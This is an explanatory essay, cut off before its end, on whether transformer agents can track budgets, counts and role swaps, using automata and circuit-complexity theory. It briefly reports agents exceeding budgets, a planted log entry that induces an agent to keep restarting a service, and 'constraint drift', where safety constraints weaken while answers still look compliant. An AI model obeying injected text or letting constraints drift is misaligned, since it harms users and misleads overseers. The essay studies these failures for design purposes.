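# Can transformer agents keep track of their own budgets, counts and commitments?

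## What is a cumulative constraint, and who keeps the count?

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action, such as a web search or a purchase, and reads the result before choosing the next one. The full sequence of its actions and observations is its trajectory. People usually set limits when they give an agent a task. Some limits, such as "no single order above 200 dollars", can be checked from the order alone. A cumulative constraint is a rule that allows or forbids the next action depending on what happened earlier in the trajectory. A total budget is the simplest example, but the term also covers rules that don't involve a running total.

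### A purchasing agent

For example, an agent might buy equipment for a small office under four rules. It may spend at most 500 dollars in total. It may write to each supplier at most twice. It may not place orders during a purchasing freeze, and the finance department announces by message when a freeze begins and ends. Each order needs approval from the staff member responsible for that category of goods. Ana, Ben, Chloe, Dev and Eva each hold one of the five approval roles (hardware, software, furniture, travel and services), and from time to time two of them swap roles.

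Suppose the agent orders a monitor for 180 dollars, a chair for 160 and a printer for 190. Each order fits the budget by itself, but together they cost 530 dollars, which exceeds it. Nothing in the printer order shows this. Similarly, a third email to a supplier can read exactly like the first, so its text doesn't show how many came before it. Ana's approval of a hardware order was valid last week but is no longer valid if she has since swapped roles with Ben.

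The same pattern appears outside purchasing too. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) describes an agent that reads a database and then emails an outsider. Each step is harmless alone, but the sequence may leak data. *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (Wen, Mo and colleagues, 2026) describes a shopping agent that completes its task but buys more than one cake and exceeds a 200-dollar budget, although the items were otherwise valid. An attacker can also exploit this gap. In a scenario from *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026), a planted log entry induces an agent to restart a service repeatedly, and the service stays down even though the agent is authorized to make every restart. The sums involved can far exceed 500 dollars, as Pogorelec (2026) reported in *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*.

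### What the model has in front of it

Whether an agent can keep such rules depends on what it has to work with when it acts. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Ordinary software around the model assembles a prompt from the instructions, the list of available tools and the user's request. The model responds with either a final message or a request for a tool call. If it requests a tool call, the software runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

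Codex's requests are stateless. Each one contains the whole conversation, so the server does not need to store the previous one. The server can reuse earlier computation when the new prompt begins with exactly the old one, but this saves work without adding memory. So the purchasing agent carries a running total from one step to the next only if the total appears in the text. The receipts for the monitor and the chair are there, perhaps tens of thousands of words back.

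All this text has to fit into the context window, the most text a model can take in and produce in one call. Developers measure it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Anthropic's *Context windows* gives a maximum of one million tokens for several of the company's 2026 models.

Almost all current language models are transformers, networks in which each layer lets every position in the text use information from earlier positions. They produce output one token at a time, and each token takes one forward pass, a run of the text through all the model's layers. The number of layers is the same whether the history contains ten orders or a thousand. Because this depth is fixed, theorists can model a pass as a circuit and prove limits on what it can do.

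A model can also write intermediate text, called its chain of thought, before it answers or acts, and read that text back as it continues. If the agent writes "180 + 160 = 340 spent", later passes can start from 340 instead of going back to the receipts. However, Anthropic describes an interface that keeps the model's thinking during a tool call but strips it from earlier turns once the user sends a new message, so a total that appeared only in the thinking can disappear while the receipts remain. Some of Anthropic's newer models can preserve thinking from earlier turns.

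Compaction, by contrast, removes the receipts. When the conversation grows too long for the window, the software replaces older parts with something shorter, often a summary by the model itself, so that the agent can continue. OpenAI says the aim is to reduce the context while preserving the state that later turns need, but nothing guarantees that result. In its *Compaction overview*, Anthropic tells developers to write their own summarization prompt if the default summary drops something a later turn needs. For example, the summary "ordered a monitor and a chair" is accurate but leaves out the 340-dollar figure.

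### What exactly must be remembered

The word "state" here has its meaning from automata theory, the study of simple machines that read a sequence of symbols one by one. Two histories, *g* and *h*, are equivalent under a rule if, for every continuation *x*, *g* followed by *x* keeps the rule exactly when *h* followed by *x* does. The state of the constraint after a history is the class of all histories equivalent to it. Informally, the state is exactly the information about the past that could still affect whether the rule is kept. *An introduction to finite automata and their connection to logic* (2010) explains that equivalent histories are merged because no later input will ever distinguish them.

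The definition also limits how small the record can be. If two histories are not equivalent, some continuation is allowed after one but breaks the rule after the other, so a record that doesn't distinguish them will give a wrong answer in one of those cases. *Lecture Notes on Automata, Languages, and Grammars* (2019) derives from this that an automaton needs a separate state for each class. John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in the 1950s that a finite automaton can check a rule if and only if the number of classes is finite, and that the smallest such automaton has exactly one state per class.

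The definition gives four rather different objects when applied to the purchasing agent. For each rule, the table leaves out the state "already broken", which no continuation can repair.

| Rule | State | Number of states | Does the order of past events matter? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 dollars in total | amount spent so far | 501, in whole dollars | no |
| two messages per supplier | a count of 0, 1 or 2 for each supplier | 3ⁿ for *n* suppliers | no |
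| no order during a freeze | whether a freeze is on | 2 | only the latest notice counts |
| approval by the right person | who holds which role | 120 | yes |

For the budget, buying a monitor and then a chair is equivalent to buying them in the reverse order, since both leave 160 dollars. Spending totals of 300 and 301 dollars are not equivalent, because a 200-dollar order is allowed only after the first. The contact limit needs a separate count for each supplier, so twenty suppliers require about 3.5 billion states. If the agent can keep discovering new suppliers indefinitely, the number of states is infinite and no finite automaton can keep the counts. The freeze needs a single bit, however many notices the finance department has sent.

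The approval roles are the odd case because the order of the swaps matters. Say Ana starts with hardware, Ben with software and Chloe with furniture. If Ana and Ben swap, and then Ben and Chloe, Chloe ends up with hardware. If the same two swaps happen in the opposite order, Ben ends up with it. A count of the swaps, or a list of who took part, is therefore not enough to work out who holds which role. The record has to be updated with the new arrangement after every swap, and five people can hold five roles in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 ways.

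With twenty suppliers, the states of all four rules together fit into 49 bits, less than seven bytes. The true minimum is slightly smaller, because once the agent has spent the whole 500 dollars it can place no more orders, so the freeze and the roles stop mattering. Kaptein and colleagues likewise argue that, for most practical policies, software can keep a small set of values, update it in constant time after each step, and never re-examine the full path. The hard part is working out the right values from a long and messy history at every step.

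Researchers can test whether a model has done so. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) builds on the Myhill–Nerode theorem to test whether a model treats equivalent histories alike and tells the others apart. One of its tests uses the board game Othello, in which different sequences of moves can lead to the same position. A transformer trained on championship games scored 0.00 for treating equivalent histories alike, and one trained on synthetic games scored 0.98, where 1.00 is perfect. Evidently a transformer can learn to merge histories correctly in this game or fail completely, depending on its training data. This is a reason not to infer from a few sensible-looking orders that an agent is tracking its balance.

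### Four jobs that look like one

Losing count is only one possible reason the purchasing agent overspends, because keeping to a limit involves four separate tasks.

The agent has to read each event correctly. It must work out whether the chair order went through or the website timed out, whether the 160 dollars include delivery, and whether copying a supplier in on a message counts as writing to them. Wen and colleagues argue that hard-coded rules alone will have trouble preventing violations such as the second cake and the broken budget. They seem right about recognizing a cake from a shop's product page, but wrong about the budget, since a few lines of code can keep the sum. Identifying an action is also different from confirming that it happened. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, built a procurement test in which a step counts as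 done only when a valid receipt exists, regardless of whether the agent says it has finished.

Once the event is known, something has to update the state. For example, it adds 150 to 340 to get 490, or records that Ben now has Ana's role. Automata theory covers this step, and most of the theory about transformers covers only this step. Proofs about updating assume that every event arrives as an unambiguous symbol.

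Predicting future cost is a different task. With 340 dollars gone, a printer for 150 is within the limit, but it leaves only 10 dollars for the toner that the office also needs. The agent has broken no rule, but it can no longer finish the job. The state records only past spending, so even an exact state doesn't include the price of toner. Sometimes even checking the next action requires a forecast. If a carrier bills freight by weight after delivery, nobody knows when the agent places the order whether it will exceed the limit. In the formal model of Kaptein and colleagues, the check likewise uses the agent's intended action, before the result exists.

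Even when the record is accurate, the agent still has to obey it. Zhang and colleagues describe an episode in which the user mentioned a step the agent had already carried out, without asking for a repeat. An accurate checklist in the prompt showed the step as finished. The model replied that the step was "already marked DONE in the checklist" but still booked it a second time. Because the checklist was correct and the model had read it correctly, more accurate bookkeeping would not have prevented the error.

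### Three places for the count

There are three ways to keep the running total. The simplest is to leave it unwritten and have the model recompute it from the history whenever it needs it. The receipts are in the context, and the forward pass that decides on the printer has to find them, ignore cancelled orders and arrive at 340. Because the model starts from the receipts each time, a mistake at one step need not carry over to the next. But the model has to process more history as the task goes on, and compaction may delete part of that history.

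The model can instead write the total into its own text and update it as it goes. Codex has a built-in tool for writing and revising a plan, and Zhang and colleagues tested a "self-ledger", in which the agent reports the status of each step in a fixed format and sees its own entries again on every turn. Updating is easy because the model needs only the old total and the new receipt. But once an error is written, every later update builds on it, and the model may also fail to make an entry. The rule itself is also at risk when it exists only as text. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) uses the term "constraint drift" for when a safety constraint loses force as agents summarize and reinterpret it, and warns that the final answer can still look compliant.

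The remaining possibility is external state, a record that ordinary software holds and updates. The context window is a cumulative limit tracked this way. For some of its models, Anthropic has software count the tokens and show the model the remaining balance after each tool call, so the model does not have to add anything up. Generation stops at the end of the window, whatever the model had planned. An external record is also the natural choice when several agents draw on the same 500 dollars, since no single agent's history then contains the total.

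That example combines tracking and enforcement, which a builder can choose separately. Software may keep an exact balance and only display it, leaving the model to obey, or it may also refuse an action that would break the rule. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) refuses such actions. Its test, which closely follows the definition of state, allows a tool call only if the history with that call added is still the beginning of some sequence that the policy permits. A limit is self-enforced if it depends entirely on the model's own tracking and restraint, with nothing outside the model that can refuse an action.

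Each of the purchasing agent's rules therefore raises two questions. The first is whether a transformer can track the state by itself, either in a single pass or by using text it has written, and whether it can still do so after hundreds of steps. The second is which parts of the job software outside the model must take over if the transformer can't track the state, or can't do so reliably enough given how serious a mistake would be.

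## What can a transformer not track in a single pass?

Suppose the purchasing agent must decide whether Ana may approve a hardware order, and nobody has written down who currently holds which role. A single forward pass then has to work this out from all the swaps in the history. Complexity theorists have proved that a forward pass can do no more than a certain kind of shallow circuit can, and they widely believe, but have not proved, that such circuits cannot follow an arbitrarily long list of swaps among five people.

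### Shallow circuits

A circuit in this sense is a network of gates that turns input bits into an answer. Each gate computes one bit from the bits wired into it. The circuit's size is how many gates it has, and its depth is the largest number of gates that a signal can pass through, one after another, before it reaches the output. Gates that don't depend on each other can work at the same time, so depth measures how long the computation takes when hardware is unlimited. Each circuit handles inputs of only one length, so theorists study families with a separate circuit for each input length *n* and ask how size and depth grow with *n*.

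TC0 is the class of problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve with AND, OR, NOT and majority gates. Constant depth means the depth is the same for every input length *n*, and polynomial size means the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*³. The gates may take any number of inputs. A majority gate outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1, and adding constant inputs lets it test whether at least *k* of the original inputs are 1. These circuits can therefore count, for example to check whether a supplier has already received two messages.

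NC1 is the class of problems that circuits can solve when each gate takes only two inputs but the depth may grow with the logarithm of *n*. Combining 1,000 bits with two-input gates takes ten levels, because each level can at best halve the number of values. A million bits take twenty levels. Everything in TC0 is also in NC1, since a network of two-input gates with logarithmic depth can replace each majority gate. No one has proved whether NC1 also contains problems outside TC0.

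### Turning a transformer into a circuit

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that constant-depth threshold circuits can simulate a transformer. Threshold gates test whether at least, or at most, *k* of their inputs are 1, and they give the same circuit class as majority gates. The proof assumes that the number of layers is fixed and that every intermediate value has at most *c* log *n* bits, where *n* is the number of input tokens and *c* is a constant. It then replaces each layer with gates.

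Each position *i* in the text has a vector *h*ᵢ. In each layer, an attention head at position *i* computes a similarity score *s*(*h*ᵢ, *h*ⱼ) for every position *j*. It divides each score by the sum of all the scores, *Z*ᵢ, and uses the results as weights to add up the vectors:

*a*ᵢ = Σⱼ (*s*(*h*ᵢ, *h*ⱼ) / *Z*ᵢ) · *h*ⱼ

A function *f*, which includes the feedforward network, combines the outputs of the heads with the old vector to give the position's new vector.

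The argument relies on limited precision in the steps that handle only a few values at a time, such as scoring one pair of positions or applying *f*. A string of *c* log *n* bits can take only 2^(*c* log *n*) = *n*^*c* values (with logarithms to base 2), so a circuit can contain a complete table of answers, with an AND gate for each row and an OR gate for each output bit. This table has depth 3 and polynomial size. If the values had *n* bits instead, the table would need 2ⁿ rows, and the argument would fail.

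The remaining steps add up *n* numbers at once. Threshold gates can do this to the required precision in some fixed depth, which Merrill and Sabharwal write as *d*⊕. The proof needs threshold gates because constant-depth circuits with only AND, OR and NOT gates cannot even compute the majority of *n* bits.

| Step | Circuit depth |
| --- | --- |
| turn tokens and positions into vectors (once) | 3 |
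| score all pairs of positions | 3 |
| add up the scores | *d*⊕ |
| scale the vectors by their weights | 3 |
| add up the scaled vectors | *d*⊕ |
| apply *f* | 3 |

The last five steps occur in every layer, so the total depth is 3 + (9 + 2*d*⊕)*d*. The input length *n* does not appear in this formula. A longer history adds more positions and more pairs to score, but the circuit can handle them in parallel, so it becomes wider without becoming deeper.

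The assumed precision exceeds that of real models when *n* is large enough, because real models use a fixed number of bits, such as 16 or 32, while log *n* grows with *n*. Logarithmic precision is enough to store the number of a position in the text, but not to store the whole history in one vector. Earlier work proved that transformers can compute anything a computer can, but it assumed unlimited precision, among other things.

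Merrill and Sabharwal also proved that a machine with only logarithmic memory can generate the required circuit for each input length *n*. Without a condition like this, a circuit family could use unrelated circuits for different lengths, with built-in answers that no algorithm could find. Their result applies only to a single pass. Writing out steps can change what a transformer is able to do because the model then reads its own earlier output.

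### Five people and a list of swaps

The 120 ways to rearrange five items form a group called S5. The S5 word problem is to find the overall rearrangement that results from applying a long list of these rearrangements in order. The purchasing agent's approval rule contains this problem. The table shows four swaps among the five staff.

| After | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Dev | Eva |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
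| start | hardware | software | furniture | travel | services |
| Ana and Ben swap | software | hardware | furniture | travel | services |
| Ben and Chloe swap | software | furniture | hardware | travel | services |
| Chloe and Dev swap | software | furniture | travel | hardware | services |
| Dev and Eva swap | software | furniture | travel | services | hardware |

If the same four swaps happen in reverse order, starting with Dev and Eva, Ana ends up with services, Ben with hardware, Chloe with software, Dev with furniture and Eva with travel. Nobody holds the same role as in the last row of the table.

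Each row is easy to work out from the row above it, but in a single pass the model doesn't have that earlier row unless the text already contains it. A circuit can add up a list of prices all at once because their order doesn't matter, but it would need some other way to shorten the calculation for the swaps.

### Why five is the hard case

David Barrington proved in 1989 that the word problem of every finite non-solvable group, including S5, is complete for NC1. This means that the problem is in NC1 and that very simple circuits can translate every other NC1 problem into it. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) points out that any other state-tracking task in this class can therefore be converted into tracking permutations.

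The idea of the proof is that a list of rearrangements can act as a logic circuit. Take two bits, *x* and *y*, and four instructions:

1. If *x* is 1, swap Ana and Ben.
2. If *y* is 1, swap Ben and Chloe.
3. If *x* is 1, swap Ana and Ben again.
4. If *y* is 1, swap Ben and Chloe again.

If only *x* is 1, Ana and Ben swap twice and nothing changes. If only *y* is 1, Ben and Chloe swap twice, with the same result. But if both bits are 1, the four swaps leave Ana with furniture, Ben with hardware and Chloe with software. The arrangement therefore changes exactly when *x* AND *y* is true. The general pattern is to do one thing, do another, undo the first and undo the second. This works only if the order matters, because otherwise everything would cancel.

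To evaluate a larger circuit, we nest the pattern, so that each of the four instructions is itself a list that changes something only if a smaller circuit outputs 1. With three people, the pattern can produce only rotations of the three roles. These rotations commute, so they cancel at the next level and the nesting fails. With four people, the nesting works for one more level. With five, there are rotations of all five roles for which the pattern gives another rotation of all five, so the nesting can continue indefinitely. Each level makes the list four times as long, so a circuit of depth log₂ *n* becomes a list of about *n*² rearrangements, which is still polynomial.

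Roughly speaking, a group is solvable if nesting this pattern some fixed number of times always leaves nothing. All commutative groups are solvable, and so are the groups of rearrangements of three or four items. S5 is not solvable, and neither is A5, the group of the 60 rearrangements of five items that take an even number of swaps. A5 is the smallest non-solvable group.

If a fixed-depth transformer with logarithmic precision could solve the S5 word problem at every length in a single pass, the problem would be in TC0. Everything else in NC1 would then be in TC0 too, so the two classes would be equal. If TC0 ≠ NC1, no such transformer exists. The same limit applies when the agent only needs to track one person, because Barrington's construction ends with either everyone in their original place or all five people moved. The answer to "does Ana still hold hardware?" is therefore enough to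 determine the circuit's output.

### Is the condition still a conjecture?

Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, called TC0 ≠ NC1 a widely held conjecture and noted that nobody had proved unconditionally that any polynomial-time problem lies outside TC0. Such statements can now go out of date within weeks. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 major open problems. Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, singled out proofs that the unique games conjecture is true and that algorithms with logarithmic memory gain nothing from randomness. In November Anthropic and OpenAI each proved VP ≠ VNP.

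TC0 ≠ NC1 appears to be neither proved nor refuted as of early December 2026. Lee (2026) still calls it the standard conjecture in *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*, dated 18 November. That paper is about language models, so it is only modest evidence that the conjecture remains open, but no solution seems to have been announced since.

VP ≠ VNP doesn't settle the matter, though it sounds closely related. The new proofs show that circuits made of additions and multiplications need more than polynomially many gates to compute the permanent of a matrix, which is the sum of all products formed by picking one entry from each row and column. *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post on Fortnow's blog Computational Complexity, explains that the result does not carry over to ordinary circuits, which work on individual bits, because these algebraic circuits could be much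 weaker.

Even proving the corresponding statement about ordinary circuits would not settle whether TC0 and NC1 differ. That statement is that polynomial-size circuits whose depth grows with the square of log *n* cannot solve certain very hard counting problems. TC0 and NC1 circuits both fit within that depth, so the proof would place those problems outside both classes. Separating the classes requires a fairly easy problem that is in NC1 but not in TC0. A proof that P ≠ NP would not automatically separate them either, and *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 3 December 2026) described P versus NP as still open, with no good approaches.

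The conjecture that TC0 and NC1 differ is widely believed, but wide belief is somewhat weaker evidence than it was a year ago. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, mentions that OpenAI and Anthropic recently refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how slow certain search problems must be. If TC0 and NC1 turned out to be equal, this particular barrier would no longer exist, but transformers still might not be able to track S5 in one pass, because TC0 is only an upper limit on what they can do. Merrill and Sabharwal leave open whether transformers can solve everything in TC0 without special instructions in the input.

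### Histories of ordinary length

According to the theorem, a model with any fixed number of layers will fail on some sufficiently long list of swaps. The theorem doesn't specify the length, which could be far longer than any real agent's history.

Rearrangements are associative, so a network can group them in any way that keeps their order. It can combine the first swap with the second, the third with the fourth and so on, all at the same time. A list of 1,000 swaps becomes 500 rearrangements, then 250, and after ten rounds only one is left. Doubling the list adds only one round, so a transformer whose depth grows with the logarithm of the list's length can solve the problem. If a round took two layers, a model with 60 layers would have room for 30 rounds, enough for about a billion swaps. These figures are only illustrative, but a purchasing agent with a few hundred swaps in its history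 is not obviously near the limit.

Transformers can also learn this method. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* trained them on lists of permutations and found that they learned one of two procedures. One resembles the pairwise scheme, and the other first uses an easily computed property to rule out some answers and then applies a similar scheme to the rest.

Language models without such training can fail much earlier. Lee gave models a list of rearrangements of five items and asked for the result, with no visible reasoning. Qwen3.5-0.8B-Base answered 296 of 299 lists correctly when they contained one rearrangement, but only 2 of 299 when they contained two. The larger Qwen3.8-27B got 3 of 100 right with two rearrangements. Random guessing would be right about once in 120 attempts. The 27B model typically gave the latest rearrangement alone as its answer.

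The theorem can't explain these failures, which involve only two events, because a circuit can combine two rearrangements using a table with 120 × 120 entries. Lee also warns that the bound doesn't establish the cause of errors on finite inputs. The models had probably never learned to combine arbitrary rearrangements without writing out the steps. When an agent loses track after three role swaps, the developer should check the training, the prompt and the wording of the messages before attributing the error to the TC0 bound.

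### Shortcuts for solvable groups

Order can matter without making a problem hard in this sense. Suppose a duty rotates among the five staff. Each "next" message passes it to the neighbour in the current direction, and each "reverse" message changes the direction. "Next, next, reverse" and "reverse, next, next" leave the duty with different people, but a shallow circuit can still work out who has it in two stages. For each "next" message, it checks whether the number of earlier "reverse" messages is even or odd, which gives the direction of that step. Then it subtracts the backward steps from the forward steps and takes the remainder after division by five.

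Liu and colleagues proved in 2023 that constant-depth shortcuts of this general kind exist whenever the group is solvable. The circuit uses a fixed number of counting stages instead of following the events one by one. Under this theorem, an office with four approval roles would be an easy case, but adding a fifth role would make it a hard one.

Transformers can still fail on problems on the solvable side of that boundary. Lee notes that the shortcuts trained models learn tend to work at the lengths seen in training and fail at longer ones. In experiments described below, Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal also found that transformers needed more layers for longer lists even when the group was solvable.

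### How often a shallow circuit can be right

So far the question has been whether a circuit can answer every input correctly. For an agent, it also matters how often the circuit would be wrong, because one that fails on a few contrived lists could still be right on 99.9 percent of the lists that occur in practice.

*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) defines the ceiling of a task as the highest probability with which any shallow circuit gives the right answer. The inputs have length *n* and are drawn from a fixed distribution, and the circuits may be randomized but have depth at most *d* and size at most *n*^*s*. The ceiling also limits a transformer that answers in one pass, or in any constant number of passes, because such a procedure is itself a shallow circuit.

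The definition distinguishes tasks that a worst-case theorem would treat alike. He and colleagues call a task inherently serial if no family of shallow circuits solves it on every input, though its ceiling may still be close to 1. A task is average-case serial if the ceiling stays below 1 by some fixed amount for all large *n*, and maximally serial if shallow circuits can do essentially no better than guessing.

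The word problem of A5 has been placed in the maximally serial class, based on a 2013 result by Miles and Viola. With logarithmic precision, this placement must also depend on TC0 ≠ NC1. If TC0 equalled NC1, a shallow circuit could compute every product in A5, and the ceiling on accuracy would be 1.

Multiplying a list of group elements is about as hard on typical inputs as on the worst ones. Given any list *g*₁, *g*₂, …, *g*ₙ, we can choose random elements *r*₁, …, *r*ₙ of the group and replace the first entry with *g*₁*r*₁, the second with *r*₁⁻¹*g*₂*r*₂, the third with *r*₂⁻¹*g*₃*r*₃, and so on. The new list is completely random, but neighbouring *r*'s cancel, so its product is the original product times *r*ₙ. Anyone who can solve 90 percent of random lists can therefore solve a hard list by randomizing it this way several times, solving each version, removing *r*ₙ from each answer and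 taking the most common result. So if shallow circuits cannot solve every list, they cannot solve 90 percent of random lists either.

On S5, a shallow circuit can be right at least twice as often as random guessing. It can tell whether the whole list amounts to an even or an odd number of swaps, which rules out 60 of the 120 arrangements. Guessing among the rest is then right one time in 60, rather than one in 120.

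These results assume random lists that grow without limit. Role swaps in an office are neither random nor very numerous, and most of them may involve the same two people. A particular agent could therefore track much longer lists of the kind it actually meets, but the theorem doesn't give the maximum length. In small transformers that He and colleagues trained to answer without written steps, accuracy stayed high only up to a list length that increased with the number of layers.

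### Networks that carry a state forward

Recurrent neural networks, or RNNs, read a text from left to right and update a stored vector at every position. The number of updates therefore grows with the length of the text, and one layer can simulate any finite automaton, including one for the five roles. But each update depends on the result of the previous one, which makes training slow on modern hardware.

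Merrill and colleagues proved that two well-known state-space models, S4 and Mamba, are confined to TC0 just like transformers, even though they carry a vector forward from one input to the next. They use the update *h*ᵢ = *A*ᵢ*h*ᵢ₋₁ + *B*ᵢ*x*ᵢ, where *x*ᵢ is the current input and *A*ᵢ and *B*ᵢ are matrices. Because the update is linear, a computer can process many positions in parallel. S4 uses the same matrix *A* at every step, so following the state only requires powers of one matrix. Mamba's matrix depends on the input but is diagonal, so it multiplies each number in the vector separately. Threshold circuits can handle both cases in constant depth. Diagonal matrices also commute with one another and cannot move values between slots, which a swap requires.

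They then trained small models on three groups, each with 60 elements: A5, addition modulo 60, and a solvable group in which order matters. The models had to give the running product after every element of a list. For each list length, they recorded the smallest number of layers that gave more than 90 percent accuracy. A single-layer RNN learned all three groups at every length tested. Transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers as the lists grew for A5 and the other group in which order matters. Transformers needed at least as many layers as S4 and Mamba, and often more.

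The result for the solvable group is the surprising one, because constant-depth circuits for it exist. Merrill and colleagues suggest that these networks may be unable to express such circuits, or may be able to express them but have difficulty learning them.

The same paper described a remedy, which is to let the whole matrix *A*ᵢ depend on the input without requiring it to be diagonal. The model can then use a different matrix for every swap. A single layer of this design learned A5 as well as the RNN did, and a computer can still combine the matrices in pairs, in logarithmic depth. The paper left open whether the design would be practical in large language models.

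Later designs are meant to do the same job with matrices that take less computation. DeltaNet uses matrices of the form *I* − *βkk*ᵀ, where the model computes the vector *k* and the number *β* from the current token. If *β* is 2 and *k* is a unit vector along the difference between two slots, this matrix swaps their contents exactly. DeltaProduct, from 2025, applies several such updates for each token. Four are enough for any rearrangement of five items, because any such rearrangement takes at most four swaps. The 2025 paper on RWKV-7, another recurrent architecture, proves that it can recognize every language that a finite automaton can, with a fixed number of layers. Such proofs show that suitable weights exist, but training on ordinary text may not find them.

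Lee's system from November 2026 uses a form of external state by moving the recurrence out of the network. The language model only identifies what each event changes, and a small program combines these changes using a 120 × 120 multiplication table.

### Which rules have this shape

Among the purchasing agent's rules, only the approval rule contains the S5 problem.

Other agents can meet the same structure in different tasks. Suppose five contractors sometimes exchange laptops, and only the person with the encrypted one may receive customer data. An agent that sees messages such as "Ben and Dev have exchanged laptops" has to follow the whole series of exchanges to know who that person is. File names can cause the same problem. If an agent renames "report" to "temp", "draft" to "report" and "temp" to "draft", it has swapped two names. If it has been told never to delete the original report,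 then after many such swaps among five files, the protected file's current name depends on every rename and on their order.

The wording of events can affect how hard they are to track. Merrill and colleagues show that tracking a chess position is NC1-complete when each move gives only the starting square and the destination, but they note that standard notation, which also names the piece, may make it easier. They make a similar point about stories in which people exchange objects. In the office, if a message says "Ana and Ben have swapped roles", the agent must know their previous roles to work out their new ones. If messages instead take the form "Ben now holds hardware and Ana holds software", the agent needs only the latest one that mentions the role in question. If the finance department announced every change this way, the approval rule would be no harder to track than the freeze.

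## Can a transformer keep a running total?

The 500-dollar budget is easier to track than the approval roles, at least in theory. A circuit of fixed depth can add up all the receipts at once and compare the sum with the limit, so the bound that probably rules out following role swaps does not rule out checking a budget. Trained transformers still miscount, mostly on histories longer than those in their training data. Whether a rule is in TC0 is also a poor predictor of how well they learn it.

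### Four rules in constant depth

A single threshold gate can check the spend cap. Each receipt gets a row of 501 wires, with one wire on for each dollar of the price, or all 501 on if the price is more than $501. The gate is connected to every row and tests whether at least 501 wires are on in total, which would mean the agent has overspent. A longer history needs more wires but no extra depth.

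Some accounts work more like a meter. Purchases raise the reading and credits lower it, but it never falls below zero. If *x*ₜ is the change at step *t* and the meter starts at zero, the reading is

*U*ₜ = max(0, *U*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ)

The order of events now matters. A 5-dollar purchase followed by a 5-dollar credit leaves 0, but if the credit comes first it has no effect, and the reading ends at 5. The formula also seems to require going through the events one at a time, but there is a way around this. Let *S*ₜ be the plain sum of the first *t* changes, with *S*₀ = 0. Then

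*U*ₜ = *S*ₜ − min(*S*₀, *S*₁, …, *S*ₜ)

To see why, suppose the formula holds at step *t* − 1. Adding *x*ₜ gives *S*ₜ minus the smallest of the earlier sums. If the result is zero or more, the smallest sum is still an earlier one, so the formula holds. If the result is negative, *S*ₜ is the new smallest sum, and the formula gives *S*ₜ − *S*ₜ = 0, which is where the meter stops.

| | Start | +3 | +2 | −4 | −3 | +5 |
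| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| plain sum | 0 | 3 | 5 | 1 | −2 | 3 |
| smallest sum so far | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| meter | 0 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 5 |

The plain sum ends at 3 and the meter at 5, because the meter was at only 1 when the 3-dollar credit was applied, so 2 dollars of the credit had no effect. The meter is above a limit *L* exactly when the changes since some earlier point add up to more than *L*. A circuit can test every possible starting point in parallel and combine the results with an OR gate.

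Whether a permission is in force depends only on the last time managers granted or revoked it. It is in force if some grant has no revocation after it, and a circuit of AND and OR gates can check all the grants at the same time. The purchasing freeze works the same way.

The total is harder to work out when the history shows only what the agent requested. Suppose the shop refuses any order that would take the total over 500 dollars, and the agent requests 300, 250, 150 and 100. The shop accepts 300, refuses 250, accepts 150 and refuses 100, so the total is 450. If the first request had been 250, the shop would have accepted the first two and refused the rest, for a total of 500. Each decision depends on the earlier ones, so adding up the requests doesn't give the total.

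For a fixed cap, a circuit can still find the requests that fit, one at a time and in order. This takes at most 500 rounds, because each accepted request adds at least one dollar. The circuit's depth doesn't grow with the length of the history, but 500 rounds is more than an ordinary language model has enough layers to perform. Receipts make this search unnecessary because they show which requests went through.

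### How attention counts

These circuits show that the bound doesn't rule out any of the four rules, but they don't show that a transformer can follow them. Attention computes weighted averages rather than sums, and you can't tell from an average how many things went into it. *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a sequence written twice. Every count doubles but the proportions stay the same, so an attention layer without information about positions gives the same output as it did for the original sequence.

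A marker at the start of the text helps a transformer count, because there is only one marker however long the text is. Yang and Chiang (2024) used such a marker in *Counting Like Transformers* to build transformers that count correctly at every length. At position *i*, the network stores a count *C* as *C*/(*i* + 1). It also divides the limit for that count by *i* + 1, so comparing the two still gives the right answer.

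However, the differences become very small. After 20,000 tokens, spending of 340 dollars appears as 0.017 and the limit as 0.025, and one more dollar changes the value by only 0.00005. In general, one event among *n* moves an average by about 1/*n*. The network needs enough numerical precision to represent this difference, and its later layers have to magnify it.

Bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, keeps eight significant binary digits, so it can store 300 but not 301. The agent may place a 200-dollar order at only one of those two totals. A network can avoid this limit by spreading a number over several components of a vector, but it has to learn such an encoding in training.

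Small transformers do learn to count by averaging. In *On the Ability and Limitations of Transformers to Recognize Formal Languages*, Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal (2020) trained some on sequences of brackets. The output of the attention layers had a correlation of about 0.99 with the number of open brackets divided by the length of the sequence.

### Counting past the training length

The same study compared transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of recurrent network, on 27 formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow some rule. Recognizing a counter language takes one or more counters, for example to check that every opening bracket has a closing one. The models had at most four layers and, for most languages, trained on 10,000 strings of up to 50 symbols. At every step they had to predict which symbols could legally come next, and a string counted as correct only if every prediction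 was right.

On three of the counter languages, all models scored 100 percent at the training lengths. The table gives the percentage of correct strings at lengths of 101 to 150.

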